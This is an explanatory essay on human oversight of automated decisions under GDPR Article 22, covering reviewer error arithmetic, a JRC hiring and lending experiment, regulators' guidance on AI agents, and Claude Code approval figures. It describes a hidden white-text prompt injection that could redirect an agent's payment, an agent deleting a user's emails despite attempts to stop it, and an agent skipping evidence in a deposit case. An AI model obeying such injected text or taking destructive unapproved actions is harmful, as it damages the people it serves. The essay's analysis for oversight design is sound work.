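Suppose software takes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 70. She also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which creates 45 new errors. There are now 115 wrong decisions, 15 more than before her review.

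To see when review helps, let p be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Then:

error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if she removes more errors than she adds, so pc must be greater than (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

c ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p

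If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one.

| Software's error rate | c ÷ f must be more than | Share of errors she must catch if she overturns 5% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | More than about 12% |
| 10% | 9 | More than 45% |
| 5% | 19 | More than 95% |
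| 1% | 99 | Impossible, even if she catches them all |

The same reviewer can therefore improve a poor tool and make a good one worse.

To reduce errors, more than half of her overrides have to be right. In the first example, only 30 of her 75 overrides were right. Her override rate of 7.5% looks much better than the 0.2% in the lending example, yet she increased the number of errors. If she had overridden only the 20 decisions she was surest about and been right on 16 of them, the number of errors would have fallen to 88.

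The formula assumes that there are only two possible results and that all errors are equally bad, but neither is always true. An officer who can also offer a smaller loan may replace one wrong result with another. And if wrongly refusing someone does twice as much harm as wrongly lending to them, the reviewer in the first example could be worth having. Suppose her 30 corrections all reversed wrongful refusals and her 45 mistakes were all loans that the bank should not have made. Counting each wrongful loan as one unit of harm, she prevented 60 units and caused 45.

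Review also has purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, connects oversight with non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. An applicant who explains her parental leave to a loan officer has been heard, even if the officer then refuses her for another reason.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the provider of a tool and the employer using it may disagree about what counts as a fair selection. If a recruiter moves a woman up the list to balance a shortlist, her change corrects an error under one definition but creates one under the other. Nobody can calculate c or f until someone has chosen a definition.

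### An experiment with people who hire and lend

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory tool. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. The team published a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, in 2024.

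In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people from the general population in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a task that stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units (€4.30), which grew to 300 units. They could return any amount to the lender. On average they solved 61 sums and paid back 108 units.

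The team then trained software to predict these results. The "generic" version used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their picks had done. The researchers gave 474 of them the fair tool and 477 the generic one, while the other 460 decided without a tool. Each tool showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic it used.

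The researchers told people with the generic tool that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might therefore lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair tool that it minimised the influence of both.

### What the professionals did

They followed the two tools about equally often, but neither very often. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

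This cost them money. The next table compares the applicants they chose with those the tools recommended.

| Average result | Generic tool | Fair tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Units repaid by the borrowers whom the tool recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |
| Sums solved by the people whom recruiters chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
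| Sums solved by the people whom the tool recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

Without a tool, the professionals chose no better than chance, and having one did not improve their choices. The tools' advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because they were trained on the same 528 applicants used to test them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the tools on other applicants.

The generic tool still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals without a tool tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair tool and, according to the 2024 paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report is more cautious, finding that both tools reduced the bias against men on average and that the reversal appeared among male professionals.

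The results on nationality are clearer. The generic tool led professionals to choose fewer Italian applicants. This shift was larger among Italian professionals than among German ones, although the Italians had not disadvantaged their compatriots when they decided alone. The fair tool didn't remove the German professionals' bias against Italian applicants.

These professionals followed the tools too rarely to benefit from their predictions, but they still passed on some of the tools' discrimination. This can happen even when people mostly ignore a tool, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, changes the totals.

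The EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit behind the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is fair, but the reviewers did not simply approve whatever the computer proposed. Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a tool's advice in favour of one's own judgement, and not as automation bias.

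The table also shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. Borrowers recommended by the generic tool repaid about five units more than those recommended by the fair tool, so a bank that judged its officers only on repayments would have pushed them towards the tool that discriminated.

### What they said guided them

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers afterwards and held workshops with some of them. The participants generally welcomed AI for processing data, but were less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how someone performs in an interview. They thought they were better than AI at judging cases individually. Their results in the experiment don't support this belief, but the experiment gave them little information that the tool didn't also have.

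When participants' own idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they tended to side with the employer. One German participant who worked in finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. This is a problem for any rule that relies on the reviewer's independence, because a loan officer may be free to overrule the software and still believe that her job is to apply the bank's preferences, including those built into the software.

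The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. These requests are reasonable, but a study of 13 volunteers cannot show how common they are.

An inspector will learn little about whether loan officers think for themselves by asking them. Gaudeul and colleagues asked everyone who had used a tool how much they had relied on it, and found no significant relation between the answers and how often people had followed it. The researchers had told people with the generic tool about its bias, but these people still rated it as fair as the others rated the fair tool.

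### Are two judges better than one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

This is a demanding comparison. If a loan officer gets 70% of cases right alone, the software 85%, and the two together 80%, the software has helped the officer, but the combination still counts as a loss because the software does better alone. The relevant figure is the rise from 70% to 80% for a bank deciding whether to give its officers a tool, and the fall from 85% to 80% for a bank whose software already decides alone.

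The average also covers very different tasks. Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse on decisions and showed more promise in creating things such as text or images. MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, explains in its account of the study that they also did better where people alone outperformed the AI. The JRC's results fit this pattern, because its professionals were making decisions, and the tool alone decided better than they did.

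Reviewing a refusal is also a decision, so the finding counts against the idea that adding a person automatically improves the result. It also suggests that a person could help when they know something relevant that the software doesn't. An officer who knows why a customer stopped paying for a washing machine, for example, may well judge that file better than the software does.

The experiments in the meta-analysis all appeared before July 2023, and the JRC's tools were random forests, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an officer would treat a 2026 language model that writes a fluent paragraph in support of each recommendation. Such a model could make mistakes harder to notice by giving plausible reasons for them, but it could also make review easier by pointing out documents in the file that contradict each other. If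 the newer model is more accurate, reviewers will also have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct recommendations that they could wrongly overturn. A bank that replaces its tool should test its reviewers again.

### Reviewers outside the laboratory

Automation bias takes two forms. People can follow a system's advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system has not raised an alert. A benefits inspector shows the first if she assumes that everyone the software flags has done something wrong, and the second if she ignores an obvious problem in a file because the software gave it a low score.

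*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) brings together much of the evidence from public services. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. For example, if one match in five were correct, the police would accept three in five.

American judges in several places, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, mostly to keep them in custody. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Their overrides added bias, even though the judges would have met most tests for meaningful involvement.

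People can also follow a system selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research on police officers who took an algorithm's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Such a reviewer sometimes agrees with the software and sometimes rejects it, so her override rate looks balanced even though the software has almost no influence on her.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child there, a tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff see the score when they decide whether to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff overrode many of the erroneous scores, a result Green acknowledges as an exception. The county says supervisors have full discretion over these decisions. Staff may also have been able to compare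 the score with the report itself, which would give them a reason to doubt the score.

By contrast, clerks in the Polish employment offices discussed earlier, where trainers warned staff that the ministry would check their corrections, rarely changed a jobseeker's profile. However careful they were, they could not correct many errors with so few changes, so the jobseekers' results were about as good or bad as the system's.

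The two services differed in too many ways to be sure that authority made the difference. Child protection staff deal with an urgent report about one family, whereas an employment office sorts large numbers of jobseekers into categories. But staff in both places had formal permission to override the system, so the same permission can lead to very different behaviour.

### Six assumptions about the person in charge

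The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, examines the gap between formal and real control in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It challenges six common assumptions:

- The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases over to a person.
- Its output does not influence the person's judgement.
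- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
- The person has the authority to decide.
- Humans and machines work better together.

To illustrate the third, the EDPS cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Experience may therefore not be enough to protect a loan officer from being misled by a system's mistake.

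For the fifth, it looks at the English school exams of 2020. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The second assumption matters most for the arithmetic. Suppose the software in the first example sends the reviewer only its 100 least certain cases, of which 40 are wrong. If she is no better than before, she corrects 30% of the 40 errors and overturns 5% of the 60 correct results. That removes 12 errors and adds 3, so the total falls from 100 to 91, whereas it rose when she reviewed every case. But this works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the EDPS warns that many systems cannot. The EDPS's example of good design is a benefits system that alerts an official when someone's income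 records conflict with the income they declared.

The other 900 decisions remain fully automated, like the applications that the lender does not pass to its officers. An arrangement that makes review more accurate can therefore leave more decisions under the ban.

Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation". The organisation should treat the system as though it were acting alone and design its oversight accordingly. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption does not mean that every such decision falls under Article 22. It is still a sensible starting point, because the organisation must then show that its reviewers make a difference rather than assume it.

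### Green's case against oversight rules

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" involvement.

He finds that people generally cannot do what the rules require, and that the rules make faulty systems look acceptable. A legislator who worries that a risk score is inaccurate may approve it because a judge has the last word. If the judge cannot reliably tell good scores from bad ones, the legislator's concern is still valid, but there is no longer pressure to fix the score.

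One of Green's examples is the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court praised such tools for improving decisions, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that these positions contradict each other, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, and it must then be good enough to justify the changes.

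He similarly argues that if officials often have to overrule a tool because it is unreliable, they should improve the tool or stop using it. The arithmetic partly supports this, since review most easily improves results when the software is bad. A reviewer who improves the results of a tool with a 30% error rate has done something useful, but her corrections are also evidence that the tool was not ready.

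The second half of the argument concerns blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had put the system into use, but the officers took the blame. The Dutch respondents who worried about loan officers and other reviewers raised the same concern.

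Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people and letting the software decide. A public authority would have to justify an algorithm before using it. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some tools, such as facial recognition for the police, however accurate they became. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

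| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an authority that wants people and software to work together must first show that this improves decisions. He suggests testing the arrangement with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use it, and monitoring it after launch. The authority must publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. His model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

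### What can be said in reply

Green argued that laws like Article 22, read literally, let an organisation escape their restrictions by adding any nominal human. Since then, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has treated Uber's symbolic reviews as no human involvement, and the CNIL has asked lenders for evidence that their officers' work is real. This narrows the loophole but does not answer his main objection, because a sincere reviewer can still make the results worse.

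A better reply to Green is that he judges oversight mostly by the quality of decisions. If the point of a hearing is that someone listens and answers for the result, people may still be entitled to one even if reviewers are less accurate than software. Green accepts that some decisions call for individual judgement. But this reply has limits, since a bank can hardly defend its reviewers by saying they treat applicants with empathy if each reviewer has one minute per file.

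The evidence is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. The screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors, and Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. Many people have failed at this work under bad conditions, but it is too early to conclude that people cannot do it.

His alternative also has weaknesses. A council can approve a poor algorithm at a meeting that few members of the public attend, and its vote would make the system look more legitimate than any clerk's signature could. Private lenders have no elected body to approve their software. Article 22 also protects the person affected by a decision, and knowing that an authority once tested the system properly may not help that person.

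The test before launch would be the easiest part of Green's proposal to adopt. The CNIL asks lenders to check the work of officers who are already reviewing applications. Green would have lenders first show that officers decide better with the particular tool than without it, and a bank could do both.

### Which safeguards have worked

Researchers have tested several ways of helping reviewers. Most of the results below come from studies Green had collected by 2021, and the last comes from the JRC.

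| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The person decides provisionally before seeing the output | Can improve joint decisions |
| The system explains its output | Did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more |
| People can see how the model works | They became worse at detecting and correcting its errors |
| Training, and instructions to check the output | Reduced automation bias somewhat but did not eliminate it |
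| A warning that relying on the tool may lead to discrimination | People followed the tool as often as others followed the fair one |

Deciding first is the most promising of these. An officer who has already written "grant" has to explain to herself why a low score should change her mind. The bank also gets a record of when she changed her answer and can later check whether she was right to. The main drawback is that she must assess the file without the help the bank bought the software to provide. The Dutch authority suggests doing this for only some cases, which seems a reasonable compromise.

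The EDPS recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale, and the CNIL wants results that an officer can interpret. But an explanation can make a bad recommendation look carefully considered. In the JRC's experiment, the tools graded each characteristic separately, yet the professionals who used them chose no better than those without a tool. This is only weak evidence against explanations, because no group used a tool without them.

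An explanation may still be more useful to the applicant than to the reviewer. The applicant with the previous tenant's phone bill could spot the mistake at once, but an officer would see only an unpaid bill and a plausible reason for refusing. Explanations are likely to help a reviewer when she can check them against a document in the file, for example, or by calling the applicant.

Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on making people aware of automation bias. In the JRC experiment, participants who were warned that a tool had a specific bias did not follow that tool less than the fair one. A general reminder on the screen is unlikely to work better.

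There is less evidence about the other popular remedies. The JRC experiment varied only the tool, so it does not show what more time or feedback would have achieved. Participants said they cared more about being correct than about being fast, which suggests that haste was not their main problem. An officer with two hundred files is in a different position, because however skilled she is, she cannot check documents she has no time to open.

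Banks can give loan officers feedback on only one of the two kinds of mistake they make. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Officers who learn only from defaults will probably become too cautious.

Planted errors mainly measure a reviewer's performance. They might also keep her alert if she knows that some files are tests, much as airport screeners look harder when they expect a fake weapon in a bag. A bank would have to find out for itself whether this works for loan applications.

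### From the experiment to the office

The JRC deliberately gave its professionals the same six facts about each applicant that it gave its tools, though the fair tools got only four. This made the comparison clean, but it removed the best reason for involving a person. The professionals could not telephone an applicant, ask for a payslip or notice a letter about parental leave, and several of those interviewed said they missed having this kind of context. The experiment therefore cannot show how much human reviewers would contribute if they knew substantially more than the tools.

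Participants also had to choose one of two strangers. A real loan officer can ask for more documents, offer a smaller sum or pass a difficult case to a colleague, and these options may prevent mistakes that a forced choice produces. The experimental tasks, adding up numbers and returning a few euros in a game, also bear little resemblance to doing a job or repaying a mortgage for 25 years.

In other respects, reviewers probably perform better in the laboratory than they would at work. Twelve pairs take only a few minutes, so their attention doesn't have time to fade. No manager was pressing the participants to work faster, and they didn't have to justify disagreeing in writing. They also knew that researchers were watching their choices. A professional who could not improve on a tool under those conditions may do worse at the end of a working week, though she would also have more at stake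 if she got a real customer's case wrong.

A bank could test this by randomly dividing its applications between officers who see the recommendation at once, officers who decide before seeing it and officers who never see it, and giving all of them the full file. Experienced colleagues who do not know which group a file came from could then reassess a sample from each. To learn how many refusals are wrong, the bank could also lend to a small random selection of the people it would normally turn down and see how many repay. This would cost it some money in defaults, but without these loans it could only compare its officers' refusals with other people's opinions.

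## AI agents: which actions need a person's approval

The professionals in the JRC experiment judged one pair of applicants at a time, and the software did nothing until they had chosen. An AI agent, by contrast, uses a language model to break a request into steps, then carries them out through other programs, such as an email account, a database or a payment service. In February 2026 CIANum, France's council for AI and digital affairs, described the promise of agents as delegating a series of tasks to software.

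To apply Article 22, someone has to identify a decision and ask whether a human took part in it. That is harder when one request to an AI agent leads to thirty actions, because the person who approves the last action may never see the others.

### How one request becomes many actions

Many agents consist of several programs. A main agent receives the request and passes parts of it to specialised agents, which can contact outside services. Each agent keeps a temporary record of the task and may also have a memory that it reuses for later requests.

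Suppose a property management company uses such a system to close the files of tenants who have moved out. An employee types "settle the deposit for flat 12". The main agent finds the lease, reads the inspection reports from the start and end of the tenancy, compares the photographs and classifies a scratch on the floor as the tenant's damage. A specialised agent obtains a repair estimate of €600. The main agent deducts this from the tenant's €900 deposit, drafts a letter and asks the employee to approve sending it.

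She sees a polite letter with a correct subtraction. She does not know that the agent skipped the page of the first inspection report that had already recorded the scratch. She approves the letter, but the tenant lost €600 when the software classified the scratch, and nobody reviewed that step.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of 12 steps right 98% of the time, it gets all 12 right only about 78% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and no later step corrects them. A mistake can also outlast the task. If the system wrongly records in its memory that a tenant damaged the floor, the false statement may resurface when the tenant applies for another of the company's flats.

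### The French note of July 2026

The CNIL and CIANum published a joint note on AI agents on 20 July 2026. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as exploratory and non-binding. The note creates no new ban and does not require a person to approve everything an agent does.

In the note, CIANum and the CNIL confirm that Article 22 applies to agents under its usual conditions. They add that a purely formal approval at the end does not exempt a decision from the article. The employee's click on the letter was probably such an approval, because she had no information that could have led her to a different result.

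Their first technical proposal is traceability. For each task, the user should be able to see which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. This record would show that the agent never opened the page about the scratch. The employee is unlikely to read thirty log entries before every click, so the record will probably help most when a tenant contests the result.

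They also propose running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can reach only the data and services it needs. The deposit agent could then open the file for flat 12 but not the company's payroll. Each agent would have its own memory, whose contents could expire after a set time.

The proposal most relevant to approval is to sort actions by risk. For each service the agent connects to, an organisation would distinguish between reading data, changing or deleting it, and sending it elsewhere. It would also consider whether the data are about subjects such as health or money. A person would have to step in before the agent carried out the riskiest actions.

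Finally, the user should have a stop control that works at any time. The note mentions a Meta employee whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. A working stop button would have prevented further deletions but not restored the emails already deleted.

CIANum and the CNIL acknowledge that their proposals still need testing against a fast-changing technology. They do not list the actions they consider critical, so each company has to decide for itself which ones are. They suggest that sector-specific recommendations could explain when an agent's work falls under Article 22 and how people should supervise it.

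TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026), a compliance company's summary, reports that the CNIL published further non-binding guidance on agents on 5 August. According to the summary, the CNIL recommends treating an agent's external actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, updating records or starting transactions, as high-risk processing that calls for an impact assessment. This goes further than the July note. But the summary also contains recommendations that it does not clearly attribute to the CNIL, so it is weak evidence that the CNIL expects an assessment whenever an agent can send an email. A company should check the CNIL's own text before relying on the summary.

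TrustArc also reports a warning that an agent chaining tasks without a human checkpoint can remove human oversight even if no single step looks high-risk. The warning fits the deposit case well, because comparing two photographs hardly looks risky but determined how much money the tenant got back.

### The Spanish guidance

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published longer guidance in February 2026. The English version, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, explains that using an agent does not always involve an automated decision under Article 22. In one example, an agent searches the internet for events, summarises them and sends employees those that match their declared interests. The agent may do all this without human help, but the result does not affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

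According to Inside Privacy's legal blog post *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, whether Article 22 applies depends on the effect of the decision and the degree of meaningful human intervention. The use of autonomous technology alone does not determine whether it applies.

The AEPD also wants controls on actions that Article 22 does not cover. An agent that emails a file to the wrong address has not taken a decision about anyone, but it may have revealed a tenant's bank details. The authority suggests that organisations consider requiring human approval in four situations:

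- The action has a high impact, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- The agent cannot undo the action. The AEPD's examples are permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments.
- The agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has set a limit, such as a maximum price for purchases.

The AEPD adds a minimum rule from cybersecurity, the "Rule of 2". An agent that can process content from unchecked sources, access sensitive information and act automatically should be supervised. An agent that answers emails can easily have all three abilities. An attacker could then email it instructions in white text on a white background, which a person would not notice but the model might follow.

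In the deposit case, such a message could contain instructions for the agent to pay the €900 into a different account. Asking the employee to approve the payment would stop this only if the screen showed her that the account number had changed.

The AEPD's conditions for effective supervision resemble the CNIL's questions for lenders. The Spanish authority also recommends regularly auditing whether the supervision works, and suggests a second reviewer where the process could seriously affect people's rights. It warns organisations against blaming the supervisor for faults in the system's design. The property company, for example, could not fairly hold its employee responsible for the scratch if it had shown her only the letter.

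### Sorting the actions in the deposit case

Neither authority has published a full classification of actions. The table below applies their criteria to the tenant's file.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Effect on the tenant | Who should act | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lease and inspection reports | Nothing to undo | Little, if the agent opens only her file | Agent alone | No |
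| Draft a reply | Yes | None while it remains a draft | Agent alone | Not to the draft itself, unless staff sign nearly every one unread |
| Send an appointment reminder | No | Little | Agent alone, to the address on file | No |
| Send her inspection report to a repair firm | No | Reveals information about her home | Agent, after approval | Normally no |
| Pay a sum that an employee has set | With difficulty | She gets her money, unless the account is wrong | Agent alone, with approval if the account has changed | No, because the employee made the decision |
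| Refuse to return €600 | Yes, by paying later | Affects her rights under the lease | Employee, before the company decides | Yes, if the agent decides alone |
| Permanently delete the photographs | No | May destroy her evidence | Agent, after approval or under a fixed retention rule | Normally no |

Whether Article 22 covers an action does not depend on whether the company can undo it. The company could correct the refusal the next day by transferring €600, yet the refusal is the action the ban most clearly covers. The company could never recover the deleted photographs, but routine deletion is not usually a decision about the tenant. If the company required a person's approval only for irreversible actions, the refusal would not get reviewed.

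The table is more permissive than the AEPD's examples, which include sending communications and making payments but don't distinguish between kinds of either. A tenant loses little if an agent reminds her of an appointment she already knew about. An employee who had to approve every such message would have less attention for the deductions.

The company has to know who set the amount even when it returns the full deposit. The CNIL applies Article 22 to accepted loans as well as refused ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that decides alone to return all €900 may be taking a fully automated decision with a legal effect, in which case the company would need an exception such as contractual necessity. If an employee has already set the amount, the agent only carries out her decision.

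The company should ask an employee for approval as soon as a finding counts against the tenant, which here is when the agent classifies the scratch as damage she caused. The employee should see both reports and both photographs side by side, and be able to reject the deduction or change the amount. An employee who first sees the case as a finished letter has to reconstruct the agent's work to find the mistake.

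### The user and the person in the file

CIANum and the CNIL write mostly about users, whose agents may build detailed profiles of them and take actions that legally bind them. In the deposit case, the user is the employee or her company, but the tenant bears the loss.

Several safeguards in the French note help the tenant only indirectly. Users could choose which actions need their approval, and they could stop the agent. An employee tired of approving deductions could then switch off the requests for anything under €1,000. That may be her choice as a user, but neither she nor the company can waive the tenant's protection under Article 22. Her agreement to use the agent also doesn't count as the tenant's explicit consent to a fully automated decision.

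Now suppose the tenant asks her own AI agent to book a holiday flat, and it pays €300 for a non-refundable stay in the wrong week. She has lost money, but it is much less clear that any organisation has taken an Article 22 decision about her. Her main questions are whether the booking binds her and who must compensate her. CIANum and the CNIL warn that it can be hard to trace such an error to the developer, the model's supplier, the company that deployed the agent or the user. The EU also abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

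The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes, although it can still apply to the company that provides the agent. The Spanish original of the AEPD's guidance, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), does not cover domestic use but notes that it may also raise legal questions. Letting users set their own limits makes more sense for personal use, because a person who tells her agent to ask before spending more than €50 is protecting her own money.

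The two situations can also occur together. The property company's agent might propose the €600 deduction and the tenant's agent accept it within a second. The company would be unwise to treat this as her explicit consent to an automated decision. The AEPD warns against letting agents give consent automatically without some form of control, and the company cannot tell from the exchange whether the tenant knew about the scratch or the deduction.

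### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic, an AI company, has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, the agent used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

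*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier Anthropic figure showing that users approved 93% of requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Like a loan officer's low override rate, these percentages don't prove that users failed to read the requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

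In an Anthropic test using commands known to be dangerous, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that automatically checks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. Even early in a session, the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have read the commands closely, and others may have read them without recognising the danger. Rest would help tired people, but those who cannot tell what a command will delete need better information or more training.

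Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. The commands concerned software, so the results may not carry over to an employee who decides about a deposit. The catch rates also don't show how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked. Still, a catch rate of 5% late in a session is very poor, and frequent approval requests would look like a reliable safeguard only if deciding about deposits were very different from approving software commands.

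Users respond differently to a plan shown before an agent starts work than to individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little attention. That is plausible, but a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% does not show how many mistakes users found.

### Asking less often

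Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reports that Claude Code already sorted actions by type. The agent could generally read files without asking the user, but might need approval to change or move them. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checks the default on several paid plans, which reduced routine requests to users.

This may work well for software commands, but it doesn't provide the human involvement that Article 22 requires. If one program proposes keeping the tenant's €600 and another approves it, the decision is still fully automated, however accurate the second program is. The property company could use a classifier to stop suspicious payments and send them to an employee, who would remain responsible for every deduction.

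A sandbox also reduces the number of permission requests, because an agent that cannot reach the payroll does not need permission to change it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone must configure each new capability. A sandbox would not have prevented the mistake with the scratch, because the agent made it using documents it was allowed to read.

The company can make some actions reversible instead of requiring approval for them. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep deleted files for 30 days. These delays give staff time to correct a mistake if someone notices it. An audit could show whether staff notice mistakes in time.

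Approving a plan in advance is less useful for decisions about people. If the employee approves "deduct the cost of any damage that the tenant caused", she has approved a sensible rule without considering this tenant's floor. The same objection applied to APB, whose criteria people had also chosen.

Asking a person to approve fewer, more important steps may bring the largest gain. Suppose the company settles 40 deposits a day and its agent takes 25 actions on each. An employee who approved all 1,000 actions at 20 seconds each would need more than five and a half hours. If only 12 of the files involved a deduction and she reviewed only those, she could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in three hours. She would have time to open both inspection reports, and the company could test her work by planting files in which the damage was already there when the tenant moved in.

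If the company cannot spare those three hours, it could keep the agent away from deductions for now. A Gouvernement du Québec guide for public bodies separates acceptable uses of agents from uses that need stronger validation and uses that an organisation should postpone. The company's agent could still collect the documents, book the inspections and pay the amounts that employees have set.

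## Attempts to loosen the ban: the EU's Digital Omnibus and the United Kingdom's 2025 Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package's changes to the AI Act are already in force, but lawmakers are still negotiating its changes to the GDPR. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Since February 2026 it has allowed software to make most decisions with serious consequences on its own, provided that people can challenge them.

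### The Commission's new wording

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's proposal, which compares with the current article as follows.

| | Article 22 today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person has the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | Such a decision may be fully automated "only where" one of three conditions is met |
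| Contract | The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |
| Authorising law | Allowed, if the law contains safeguards | Unchanged |
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Unchanged |

AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, likewise objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

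That is only partly right, because "only where" still forbids every fully automated decision outside the three cases. The new wording is also clearer in one respect, since nobody could mistake it for a mere right to object, the reading that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA. But the order still matters, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they would have less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way.

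The change to the contract condition matters more. At present, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work, and asking an employee to decide is often such a method. Recital 38 of the Commission's proposal explains that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The company would compare only automated solutions, and should choose the less intrusive one if several work equally well.

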